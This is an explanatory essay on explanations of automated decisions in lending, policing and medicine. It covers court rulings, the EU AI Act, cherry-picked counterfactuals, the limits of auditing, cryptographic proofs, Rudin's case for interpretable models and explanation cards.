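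The Court held that criteria are not pre-determined if a self-learning system can change them, or their weights, without human intervention or review. It added that the opacity of AI might make it impossible to understand why a program had flagged someone. That person could then lose the chance of an effective remedy, particularly if they wanted to challenge the result as discriminatory.

The authorities must disclose more once a dispute reaches court. Before then, they may keep the criteria confidential, but the person must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that this is meant to help the person decide whether to go to court. In the Dublin experiment, however, explanations made people less inclined to appeal. In court, the judges must be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision, including the criteria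 and how the program applied them. The person concerned must be able to examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

A list of SHAP values might help with the first stage but would not be enough for the second, because the judges must be able to see the criteria themselves. In Loomis's case, neither the defendant nor the judges saw how COMPAS weighed its factors.

Another article on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the scope of the ban on self-learning systems is debatable. A model that developers train once and then freeze does not change its own criteria, so the ban's wording may not cover it. But such a model can be just as opaque, and the Court's argument about effective remedies would apply to it equally. The judgment also interprets only the passenger-data directive, so a defendant challenging another police tool with it would have to persuade a court to extend the Court's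 reasoning.

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity. The Act classes police tools that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk if they do not rely solely on profiling. The right to an explanation in Article 86 can therefore cover these tools, but EU or national law may restrict it.

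## Misleading explanations and the limits of checking them

A lender that explains a refusal usually chooses the explanation method, its settings and the comparison group, and must also defend the decision if the applicant complains. It therefore has a reason to prefer an explanation that sounds lawful and gives the applicant little to argue with, such as "insufficient credit experience", which few people would consult a lawyer about.

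### When interests conflict

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are unsuitable for the law's purposes when the people giving and receiving an explanation have conflicting interests. They distinguish cooperative situations, such as developers looking for a fault in their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining why it refused a loan. The developers want the most revealing explanation they can get, but the bank does not, because the applicant could use it as evidence of discrimination.

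People can use an explanation to contest a decision or do better next time only if it is true. Someone who gives false explanations eventually loses credibility with people they deal with repeatedly. But an applicant refused credit may never deal with the bank again and cannot check its explanation, so the bank risks less by giving a false one.

Bordt and colleagues also argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so the bank can choose among many defensible ones. They found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant when they used a common type of black-box model trained on German credit data. The explanation can also depend on which model is used. Two models that predicted the course of diabetes agreed on 94 per cent of cases, but SHAP could give quite different explanations when both made the same prediction.

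Although a decision has no single true reason, a lender can still give a false one. If a model has no input for employment, a letter that gives a short time in a job as a reason is false, whichever method the lender used to produce the explanation. Regulation B and the Court of Justice's judgment in CK's case both rule out such a letter. Neither specifies which of several accurate explanations the lender should send, so the lender can still choose among them.

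The interests of lenders and applicants also conflict only partly. Lenders make money from people who repay, so a lender gains if a refused applicant pays off an old debt and reapplies. Their interests diverge most when an accurate explanation would expose a mistake or an unlawful reason for the refusal, which is also when the applicant most needs that explanation.

### Selective choice, negligence and deception

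A lender can mislead applicants without telling them anything false. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), Hinns, Goethals and colleagues imagine a bank whose model uses income, gender and years in work. The bank tells Alice, a rejected applicant, that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years in work. She gets a raise, applies again two years later and succeeds. But the bank had also found that her first application would have been approved if she had been a man. It sent her the explanation with two changes instead of this one, which changed only her gender, even though it had stated a preference for explanations with the fewest changes.

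Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if the bank's procedure could have produced another that ranks higher under the bank's own rule. This definition assumes that the bank fixed its rule before it saw the candidate explanations, so nobody can use it to show that a bank without a rule cherry-picked.

*Negligence* means sending reasons without taking reasonable care to check their accuracy, for example by never measuring how well a surrogate fits. The lender may believe its letters. The student loan company Earnest settled allegations in Massachusetts that included inadequate testing. *Deception* requires knowledge, as when a lender gives a reason it knows to be false or arranges its explanations to hide what the model does. Hinns and colleagues cite research showing that discriminatory models can have innocuous-looking LIME and SHAP explanations.

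The applicant may receive the same two lines in all of these cases, but the legal consequences differ. In the United States, a refusal notice must be accurate whatever the lender intended. Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error only if the lender shows that the error was mechanical, electronic or clerical, was unintentional, and happened despite procedures reasonably designed to prevent such errors. A lender that never tested its explanation software would find the last condition hard to meet.

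Lenders are harder to punish for choosing selectively among possible reasons. The official commentary accepts more than one comparison group, so a lender may lawfully use the one that yields the less awkward reason. In Alice's case, a US lender would have broken the law by using her gender, whatever reason it gave in the letter. The choice of reason matters because it can keep her from finding out that the lender used her gender.

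Under the GDPR, a company that breaches people's rights, including the right to an explanation, can be fined up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators must consider whether the company acted intentionally or negligently. The bank's letter to Alice would probably breach the GDPR if it was all she received, because the Court of Justice requires that people can understand which of their data the decision-maker used, and the letter left out her gender. But even a fine this large will not deter a bank that expects nobody to notice the breach.

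### The case for secrecy

Lenders also have legitimate reasons to disclose less. One is that applicants may change the behavior being scored without becoming more likely to repay. For example, phone-based lenders score people partly on how they use their phones, so someone who learns that frequent calls raise the score can make more calls.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) describes a field experiment on this problem in Kenya, where an estimated 27 per cent of adults had an outstanding loan from such a lender at the time. The researchers gave 1,557 people an app that imitated these lenders and paid them according to how they used their phones. They estimated how hard it was for people to change each kind of behaviour, and used the estimates to design rules meant to work even when people respond to them. A lender worried about gaming could likewise rely on facts that are hard to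 fake instead of keeping its rule secret.

Applicants may also respond by improving their finances. *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior* (2020) assumes that people follow advice when doing so leaves them better off overall. The decision-maker then recommends the change that benefits the decision-maker most, among those the person would be willing to make. Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by moving savings to another account or by paying off an overdue card. Moving the savings leaves the chance of repayment at 70 per cent, while paying off the card raises it to 85 per cent. The lender would recommend paying off the card.

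Both sides may benefit, but the lender has again chosen an explanation in its own interest, and the applicant never hears about the cheaper route. The lender also has to know that clearing the card makes borrowers more likely to repay, and isn't just something careful borrowers tend to do. The paper cites an argument that distinguishing improvement from gaming requires a full causal model, which few lenders have.

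A second worry is that rivals could use explanations to copy a lender's model. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) showed in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations* that someone who collects a model's counterfactual explanations can build a faithful copy of it, even with few queries, so limiting queries helps less than a lender might hope. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) adds that explanations can leak information about the people whose records trained the model, and looks for ways to offer recourse with less leakage.

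These reasons justify controlling who sees what, but not telling applicants nothing. One letter reveals far less than a copy of the model would, and a court or regulator can examine the rest in confidence, as the Court of Justice requires when a company claims a trade secret. The gaming argument also fails for facts that people cannot change, such as the age of their oldest account. Secrecy protects dishonest lenders as well as honest ones, so the more a lender withholds from applicants, the stronger the case for letting someone else examine the model.

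### One letter, or thousands

An applicant with a single letter may recognise a mistake about themselves, as Aisha could when her bank got her debt-to-income ratio wrong, but they cannot find out whether a true fact affected the score. Alice had even less evidence, because the bank's advice to her worked and she had no reason to suspect it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that people should have access to evidence before a dispute reaches court.

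Applicants could pool their letters, perhaps with the help of an advocacy group. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024), Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg calculate how many cases such a group would need. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule and a region, the set of similar people the rule is supposed to cover. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model give different decisions. The group chooses how much error to tolerate and tries to estimate how many of the lender's explanations exceed that limit.

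To test an explanation, the group needs the decisions on other people in the same region, and the regions can be tiny. Suppose the features are independent and a region contains everyone who falls in the same quarter of the population as the applicant on every feature.

| Number of features | Share of people in the region | Expected number among 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 625 |
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | About 10 |
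| 10 | 1 in 1,048,576 | About 0.01 |

The group could estimate the error well with two features, but with ten it would need about a million cases to expect even one other person in the region.

One might hope to get round this by combining weak evidence from many regions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this does not work in general. Let λ be the share of people in the smallest region, ε the inaccuracy the group will accept in its estimate, and c₀ and c₁ fixed constants. For any method of auditing, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate has at least a one in three chance of being too inaccurate, unless the number of cases n satisfies

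n > c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)).

When ε is small, the number of cases needed grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The paper also describes an audit that succeeds with a number of cases proportional to 1/λ, so whether auditing is feasible depends largely on the size of the regions.

A lender cannot always solve the problem by using larger regions, because a simple rule may not fit the model's decisions across a larger region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the model's decisions follow curved boundaries. For some people, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that maximum coverage is less than one person in a billion.

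The theorem describes the worst case, and a particular lender's explanations may be easier to audit. Anchors, whose if-then rules can cover many people, are auditable when there are only a few features. The theorem does not cover SHAP, because SHAP values do not come with a region or a rule. But Günther and colleagues showed that, for complex enough models, a collection of SHAP explanations cannot rule out any pattern of predictions, so a group has little reason to think it could audit a lender by collecting them.

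In other ways, a real group would be worse off than the theorem assumes. Refusal letters don't state the region or the rule. The group would also need cases from people who got their loans, and those people have little reason to take part. Sharing detailed explanations can also expose members' private data. According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, researchers have reconstructed people's private inputs from their Shapley values, most easily when the model was a neural network.

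A group can still catch a particular falsehood, since one contradiction can be enough, but proving that a lender has been honest takes far more evidence. Suppose a lender says it uses a linear scorecard with no interactions. Its letters tell women that they would have got the loan with an income above €50,000, and tell men that they would have got it with an income below that. On such a scorecard, a higher income counts in the same direction for everyone, so the letters and the lender's description cannot both be true. Hinns and colleagues use a similar example to show that a definite statement about the type of model makes some false accounts detectable.

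### Auditors who can run the model

An auditor with *query access* can submit any application and see the decision and the explanation. This is enough to check whether the features listed in an explanation affect the output. Bordt and colleagues point out that such an auditor can usually do better by ignoring the explanations. In Alice's case, the auditor could submit her application once as a woman and once as a man, and find out what the bank left out of its letter.

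This is a strong argument against relying on explanations to supervise lenders, but explanations may still help applicants, who cannot run the model. Alice also needs someone to run those two queries for her.

Query access works only if the company answers the auditor as it answers everyone else. In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had monitored the searches regulators used to find scam adverts in Japan and removed the adverts those searches turned up, which made the problem look smaller than it was. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues cite this report in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026).

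Very few false answers can distort an audit. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates for two groups of 200 applicants. Two altered answers are enough to hide a gap of one percentage point. The auditor can include some applications whose true outcomes it already knows, and compare the answers. If the company cannot recognise these test cases, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ,

where m is the number of altered answers, n the number of applications and k the number of test cases. With 20 test cases among the 400 applications, the auditor has only about a 10 per cent chance of catching two altered answers, but an 88 per cent chance of catching 40.

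Godinot and colleagues therefore propose making the company answer a much larger set of applications and using cryptography to hide which ones the auditor will use. To conceal the gap, the company would have to falsify many more answers, which makes detection more likely. Their method requires no change to the model, but it tests only whether decisions are fair, not whether their explanations are accurate.

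### Regulators with the model and the code

A regulator with the model, the code and the data can rerun everything the lender says it did. Hinns and colleagues used a public dataset on incomes to test how well such an examiner could detect selectively chosen explanations. The explanation provider had avoided counterfactuals that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When it claimed to choose the closest counterfactual, the examiner found discrepancies among the first ten people. When it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, the examiner found none among the first ten and only eight among the first hundred. Many counterfactuals involve the same number of changes, so the provider can often choose among several without breaking this rule.

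Selection is much harder to detect if the lender does not disclose the starting points for its random searches. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes on average than the unrestricted ones, so an examiner cannot recognise selection from quality scores such as the number of changes. Even with full disclosure, an examiner who reproduces an explanation learns only that the stated procedure could have produced it, not whether the lender tried other procedures and discarded the results.

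Hinns and colleagues conclude that regulators should reduce the number of choices in advance instead of trying to detect abuse afterwards. Regulators could set the method, the ranking rule and the starting points for a whole sector, such as banking. This common standard would sometimes suit an applicant's question badly, but lenders could no longer tailor it to the case.

Regulators also need enough staff to use their access. Bordt and colleagues warn that re-examining a system built by a large team may be impossible in practice, even with access to every file. Because there is no single correct explanation, an examiner may find it hard to object to a model or setting that produces convenient reasons if it predicts well.

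### Proofs that keep the model secret

Cryptography makes it possible to check an explanation's calculation without seeing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for LIME.

Before any applications arrive, the lender publishes a *commitment*, a short code computed from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the code, but the lender cannot later swap in a different model that matches it. The lender either commits to LIME's settings in the same way or publishes them. When an applicant asks for an explanation, the applicant's software sends a random number, and the lender combines it with one it committed to earlier. The result determines which altered copies of the application LIME uses, so the lender cannot keep drawing new samples until it likes the reasons.

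The lender then produces a *zero-knowledge proof*, which lets the applicant's software verify that the lender calculated the prediction and the explanation correctly, without revealing the weights. To save time, the proof shows only that the lender's surrogate is very close to the best one under LIME's formula, rather than repeating LIME's regression.

Yadav and colleagues also tested a variant called BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and then explains how the model behaves around that case. This helps when an applicant is so far from the threshold that all the altered copies get the same decision. The table gives the average computing resources needed for small neural networks.

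| | Standard LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Checking the proof | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

The applicant has very little work to do. If a lender refused a thousand applicants a day, processing each day's refusals would take about 19.5 hours on the server used in the tests, which had 64 processors and 256 GB of memory. A bank could manage that, but the tested models were very small. The networks had two layers of 16 units and the random forests had five or six trees, whereas some of the credit models discussed earlier use 200 trees. The tests also used 300 altered copies per explanation, while LIME's default is 5,000.

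A valid proof would rule out some kinds of cheating, such as using one model for decisions and another for explanations, but it would not show that the explanation was any good. In the guarantor example, one surrogate gave some weight to income and debt and the other gave them none, yet both were calculated correctly, using different neighbourhoods. The lender could commit to either and prove that it had followed the procedure. Günther and colleagues' negative results also assume perfectly computed explanations, so an explanation can be uninformative even when its computation is proved correct.

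Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot prevent a lender from training a biased model to produce innocuous explanations. Ruling this out would require a further proof about the training. They regard faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation as separate conditions that an explanation must meet. The system's proof also does not cover false entries in the applicant's file or a loan officer who overrules the model.

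Lenders can use the same cryptography to prove facts about their decisions rather than about their explanations. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) proposes such proofs as evidence for auditors checking whether a company complies with regulation. *ZK-SR117* (2026) applies the idea to US bank supervision, using 32,768 real mortgage applications from 2022 to prove the difference in a model's approval rates between two groups. The 32 proofs took less than four seconds each, and the proved difference was within 0.0029 of the true value on held-out data.

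The bank could prove this figure without revealing its model or its customers' records, but a refused applicant could not tell from the figure whether their own refusal was wrong.

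## Alternatives to a bare surrogate explanation

A lender could avoid the surrogate by using a model that people can read. It could instead keep the surrogate and add the facts needed to interpret it, or give applicants protections that don't depend on explaining the model.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; journal version 2019) makes the best-known argument for interpretable models. If a simple explanation always matched the black-box model, a lender could discard the black box and decide with the explanation instead, but an explanation that does not always match is sometimes wrong. For tabular data, where each column is a meaningful feature such as income, an interpretable model often predicts just as well, so there is little reason to accept wrong explanations.

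Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates the black box. The opening step holds for explanations of that kind but not for others. In the guarantor example, it is exactly true that the applicant would have got the loan with a guarantor, but a lender could not use that fact to score the next applicant. A partial explanation can therefore be true, though Rudin replies that it may leave out so much that it makes no sense. In one example, the heat map for why a picture might show a husky looks almost the same as the map for why it might show a flute. A partial explanation is useful only to someone who knows how much it covers, and refusal letters do not include that information.

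Rudin also argues that if a surrogate agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong and nobody can trust any of them. This overstates the problem for the lender, which can compare the two outputs before sending each letter. Among 1,000 refusals, it could find the 100 or so mismatches and explain those in another way. The applicant cannot make this comparison. Some of the other 900 letters could also be wrong, because a surrogate can reach the same output as the model for different reasons. For example, it can rely on race to imitate a model that never uses it, as may have happened in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

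Rudin uses predictive multiplicity to explain why simple models so often match the accuracy of complex ones. If the data allow many different models of similar accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. That is a good reason to look for a simple model, but only experiments can show whether an accurate one exists for a given problem.

### Accuracy on tabular data

CORELS, an algorithm that searches for short lists of if-then rules, picks the list that minimises

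share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ set to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. For defendants in Broward County, it produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. Rudin reports that this list and COMPAS have similar rates of both correct and mistaken predictions, although COMPAS uses more than 130 factors by Rudin's count (the company says six). COMPAS was not hard to match, since the error rates ProPublica published imply that it classified only about two-thirds of defendants correctly.

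The list would still have let defendants show that an error changed their prediction, which Glenn Rodríguez could not do with COMPAS. If a clerk records two previous offences for a 22-year-old who has only one, the defendant can show that this mistake alone produced the prediction. The list also predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record because of his age and sex. That rule may be unfair, but anyone can see it and a lawyer can quote it in court.

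Rudin also describes a five-item scorecard that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with two previous arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, gets one point for age and one for the arrests. Two points correspond to a risk of 73.1 per cent. If one of the arrests turns out to be somebody else's, the score falls to one point and the risk to 50 per cent.

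Health data show a similar pattern. An *additive model* draws a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results, so a doctor can read the contribution of blood pressure from a graph. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compared several such models on 70,692 records of diabetes risk factors, using AUC, a measure on which guessing scores 0.5. Logistic regression scored 0.825. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a leading additive model, gained very little from its extra flexibility, scoring 0.829, or 0.831 when it could also use pairs of features. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025) reports that the additive models Caruana and colleagues built in 2015 for pneumonia risk and readmission performed about as well as black-box models on hospital records.

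In credit, the black-box model usually compared with interpretable ones is XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Schwartz and colleagues compared it with logistic regression and an EBM on loans from the US platform Lending Club. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire, 2026) tested a logistic regression scorecard combined with an XGBoost model trained to correct its errors. The data were credit card defaults in Taiwan and a survey of four East African countries, where predicting who had a bank account stood in for lending decisions. The table gives the AUC in each case.

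| Data | Logistic regression | Alternative | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.665 | 0.674 (EBM) | 0.669 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | 0.776 (hybrid) | 0.775 |
| East African bank accounts | 0.854 | 0.869 (hybrid) | 0.873 |

The Lending Club result supports Rudin's argument, since a readable model slightly outperformed the others. Ten of the 87 features were enough for nearly the same performance. However, Schwartz and colleagues did not tune their models extensively, and more tuning might change the ranking.

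The Taiwanese result is less favourable, because the plain scorecard performed much worse than XGBoost. The hybrid matched XGBoost only by becoming partly opaque. By Kanziga and colleagues' measure, the scorecard supplied at least nine-tenths of the prediction for only 6.3 per cent of borrowers. In FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025), XGBoost also outperformed logistic regression on US credit bureau and bank account data. It was up to 2 per cent more accurate and allowed lenders to approve more people. But logistic regression is the least flexible of the readable models, so this gap does not show how an additive model would have performed.

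### What readability is worth, and what it costs

A model can count as interpretable and still be hard to read. Koike argues that the curves in additive models are often too jagged to compare with what experts know. Koike's own model replaces them with 15 smooth hills or dips, each covering at most two features, and scored 0.824 on the diabetes data. Schwartz and colleagues found that, in their EBM, people with high salaries and small loans seemed more likely to default than people with low salaries and large loans, which defied financial sense. Removing all such feature pairings lowered one measure of accuracy by at most 0.4 per cent. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but also found that interpretable models were not inherently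 more explainable.

Even a long model can produce short reasons if it has the right form. Rudin describes a lender that refuses anyone who meets at least one condition on a list, such as having both a recent missed payment and a high share of overdue accounts. The list might contain hundreds of conditions, but the lender needs to show an applicant only one that they met, and that condition is an exact reason for the refusal. But an applicant who met two conditions needs to see both, because they would still be refused if they fixed only one.

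A small loss of accuracy can be expensive for a large lender. Suppose a bank has lent £10 billion and would earn 0.15 percentage points less a year with a readable model. It would lose £15 a year on a £10,000 loan, but £15 million a year across all its lending. Applicants could also lose out. If the black-box model lets the bank approve another 1 per cent of 500,000 applicants at the same default rate, 5,000 fewer people would get loans with the readable model.

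The bank would save some money by not having to test and defend a surrogate. It might also recover some of the lost accuracy, because people can find mistakes in a model they can read. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 per cent, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

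Trying to gain a little more profit can also make explanations worse. *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring* (Ballegeer and Bogaert, 2025) found that models tuned to reduce lenders' costs had less stable SHAP and LIME explanations, especially when one outcome, such as default, was much rarer than the other.

### Images and free text

Rudin's argument is weakest for data without meaningful columns, such as images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of pixels would not explain a decision. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) states that neural networks are generally the best models where data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

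For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures, and the similarities it displays are the ones it uses to decide. Such networks have been about as accurate as the ones they replaced. A radiologist could check whether two patches of lung look alike, but the network learns its own measure of similarity, so the radiologist may not be able to tell why it matched them.

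Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that, for text, the choice Rudin offered has largely disappeared: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." This is true of systems that have to read letters or medical notes, but it does not apply to a lender that scores applicants on ten numbers.

Leonelli proposes dividing the work between a language model and a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities connecting them. When someone claims a benefit, the language model would extract facts such as income, residency and employment from the documents. The network would then do the reasoning and send inconsistent facts back for another reading. The claimant could dispute a particular fact or connection. Leonelli treats the translation from words into variables as an unsolved problem. If the language model misreads a payslip, the later reasoning can be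 transparent and still reach the wrong answer, so the agency would also need to show claimants the extracted facts.

### Explanation cards

A lender that keeps its black-box model can still tell people how far to trust an explanation. Günther and colleagues proposed explanation cards for this purpose. They begin with what an applicant is likely to assume after reading a counterfactual:

- Doing more than the advice requires, such as saving extra money, will not undo the approval.
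- The advice will survive changes in other features, such as growing two years older.
- Similar applicants get the same decision and the same advice.

A counterfactual does not guarantee any of this, so the lender has to check each assumption against the model. Checking is easy in Günther and colleagues' loan example because it uses a decision tree, and everyone with the same answers to the tree's questions gets the same decision. The software collects the answers that lead to an approval, and the lender prints them on the card as conditions.

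The applicant in the example is the one advised to put 100 marks in a savings account without opening a current account. According to the card, saving more than 100 marks would also work, and housing and other loans make no difference. The card also shows that similar applicants aged under 26.5, with no current account and less than 100 marks saved, get the same refusal and the same advice. This reveals that the tree uses age, which the advice alone would have hidden.

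Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual becomes informative, in their sense of narrowing down the model's other predictions, if the lender also states a region in which it holds. Without that region, a promise that extra savings would change the decision covers only people identical to the applicant in every other respect, and if the features are continuous, almost certainly no such people exist.

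Lenders can train a black-box model to guarantee that, for example, more late payments never improve a score. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much such constraints lowered AUC on five credit datasets. The reductions ranged from zero to 2.9 per cent, and were usually less than 0.2 per cent on large datasets. A 0.2 per cent reduction would lower an AUC of 0.800 to about 0.798.

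The medical card is for a doctor who wants to understand a prediction of heart disease. It shows the patient's SHAP value for each feature alongside those of the 50 most similar patients. In the example, these are men aged 29 to 62 whose blood pressure, cholesterol and other readings fall within stated ranges. The software then varies these patients' ages, keeps everything else fixed and records how each prediction changes. Two dotted lines on the chart mark the largest and smallest changes.

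The doctor can read the trend in the SHAP values as roughly the effect of age on the prediction if the lines are close together, but not if they are far apart. The card would therefore have warned the doctor who assumed that a 43-year-old's predicted risk would be higher at 53.

The reasoning depends on the model being nearly additive for these patients. Let d be the number of features, and suppose that once a feature's value is known, its SHAP value still varies among the patients with a variance of at most ε. Günther and colleagues prove that some additive model then matches the black box with an average squared error of at most

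d² × ε.

With ten features and ε = 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, so the typical error is at most 0.1. With ε = 0.001, the typical error could be as large as 0.32, which is too large to be useful if the predictions are probabilities.

| What the reader sees | What the reader can conclude | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Loan card: conditions for approval | Saving 150 marks would also work | The lender still uses the same tree, and the applicant's other relevant details have not changed |
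| Loan card: who else gets the same advice | A similar applicant who got the loan is evidence against the card | The card describes "similar" completely |
| SHAP card: lines close together | The trend roughly shows how age changes the prediction | The model treats other patients in the region like the ones tested |
| SHAP card: lines far apart | The trend is no guide to the effect of age | Nothing further |

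The conditions on the loan card follow exactly from the tree, but the dotted lines on the heart disease card come from a sample of patients, so another patient in the same region could fall outside them. A short tree hardly needs explaining, however. For a model with hundreds of trees, the lender would need a harder calculation to find a safe region, which might be too small to help anyone. Neither card shows what causes heart disease or what helps people repay loans.

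Günther and colleagues left user studies for future work, so it is not known whether applicants and doctors would read the cards correctly. The lender also writes its own card. But a regulator can test the card's specific claims by running the model, whereas a stated reason such as "insufficient credit experience" is harder to test.

### Measures that leave the model unexplained

Some protections do not require anyone to understand the model. The simplest is to show people the data held about them and correct the mistakes. This is much easier when the model uses fewer items of data. If clerks enter 1 per cent of items wrongly, 73 per cent of forms with 130 items will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3 per cent of forms with three items. Access to the data cannot help someone whose file is accurate but whom the model treats badly.

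A human reviewer can help that person if the reviewer is allowed to consider new evidence and reverse the decision. The reviewer also has to know which factors the score includes. According to Rudin, the COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not realise this. A judge who assumes that the score includes it may give the crime too little weight.

Published error rates show how often a system fails and for whom. They are easier to produce for courts and hospitals than for lenders, because a lender cannot learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them as a test. Error rates also cannot show whether a particular refusal was a mistake.

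Outside testers can look for problems that can't be seen in any single case. They could, for example, repeat a check that Kanziga and colleagues ran on their own hybrid model. In the East African data, the model's opaque part played a large role 18 percentage points more often for rural people than for urban people, and 32 points more often for people with at most a primary education than for those with more schooling. There was almost no difference between men and women. It would thus have been hardest to give a clear reason to the people with the least education.

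The table compares these measures with the various kinds of explanation.

| Measure | Understanding | Recourse | Contestability | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate or SHAP list alone | Partial | Unreliable | A place to start looking | Weak |
| Interpretable model, made public | Good if the model is short | Good while the model stays in use | Good, since people can show that an error mattered | Good |
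| Counterfactual with a card | Partial | Good within the stated limits | Some, because others can test its claims | Some |
| SHAP with a card | Good for trained readers | Limited to features whose lines are close together | Some | Some |
| Access to data and correction | Little | Little | Good for factual errors | Little |
| Human review with power to reverse | Depends on the reviewer's reasons | Little | Good | Little, unless the results are public |
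| Published error rates | Of the system, not the case | None | Weak for one person | Good |
| Outside testing | Of the system, not the case | None | Useful for group complaints | Good |

None of the measures in the last four rows requires a company to try an interpretable model. Rudin suggests two rules that would. The stricter one would ban a black-box model from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would have banned XGBoost for the Lending Club loans, where the EBM did better, but for the Taiwanese credit cards the plain scorecard was not accurate enough to trigger the ban. The milder rule would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models were on the same problem.

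Either rule would need a standard for how hard a company has to look. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven interpretable methods on 79 classification datasets and found that none was consistently best, so a company that tried only one could easily miss a good model. Methods that search for very compact models also took significantly longer to train. Rudin accepts that the stricter rule, if applied too broadly, could discourage companies from working on problems where machine learning would help.
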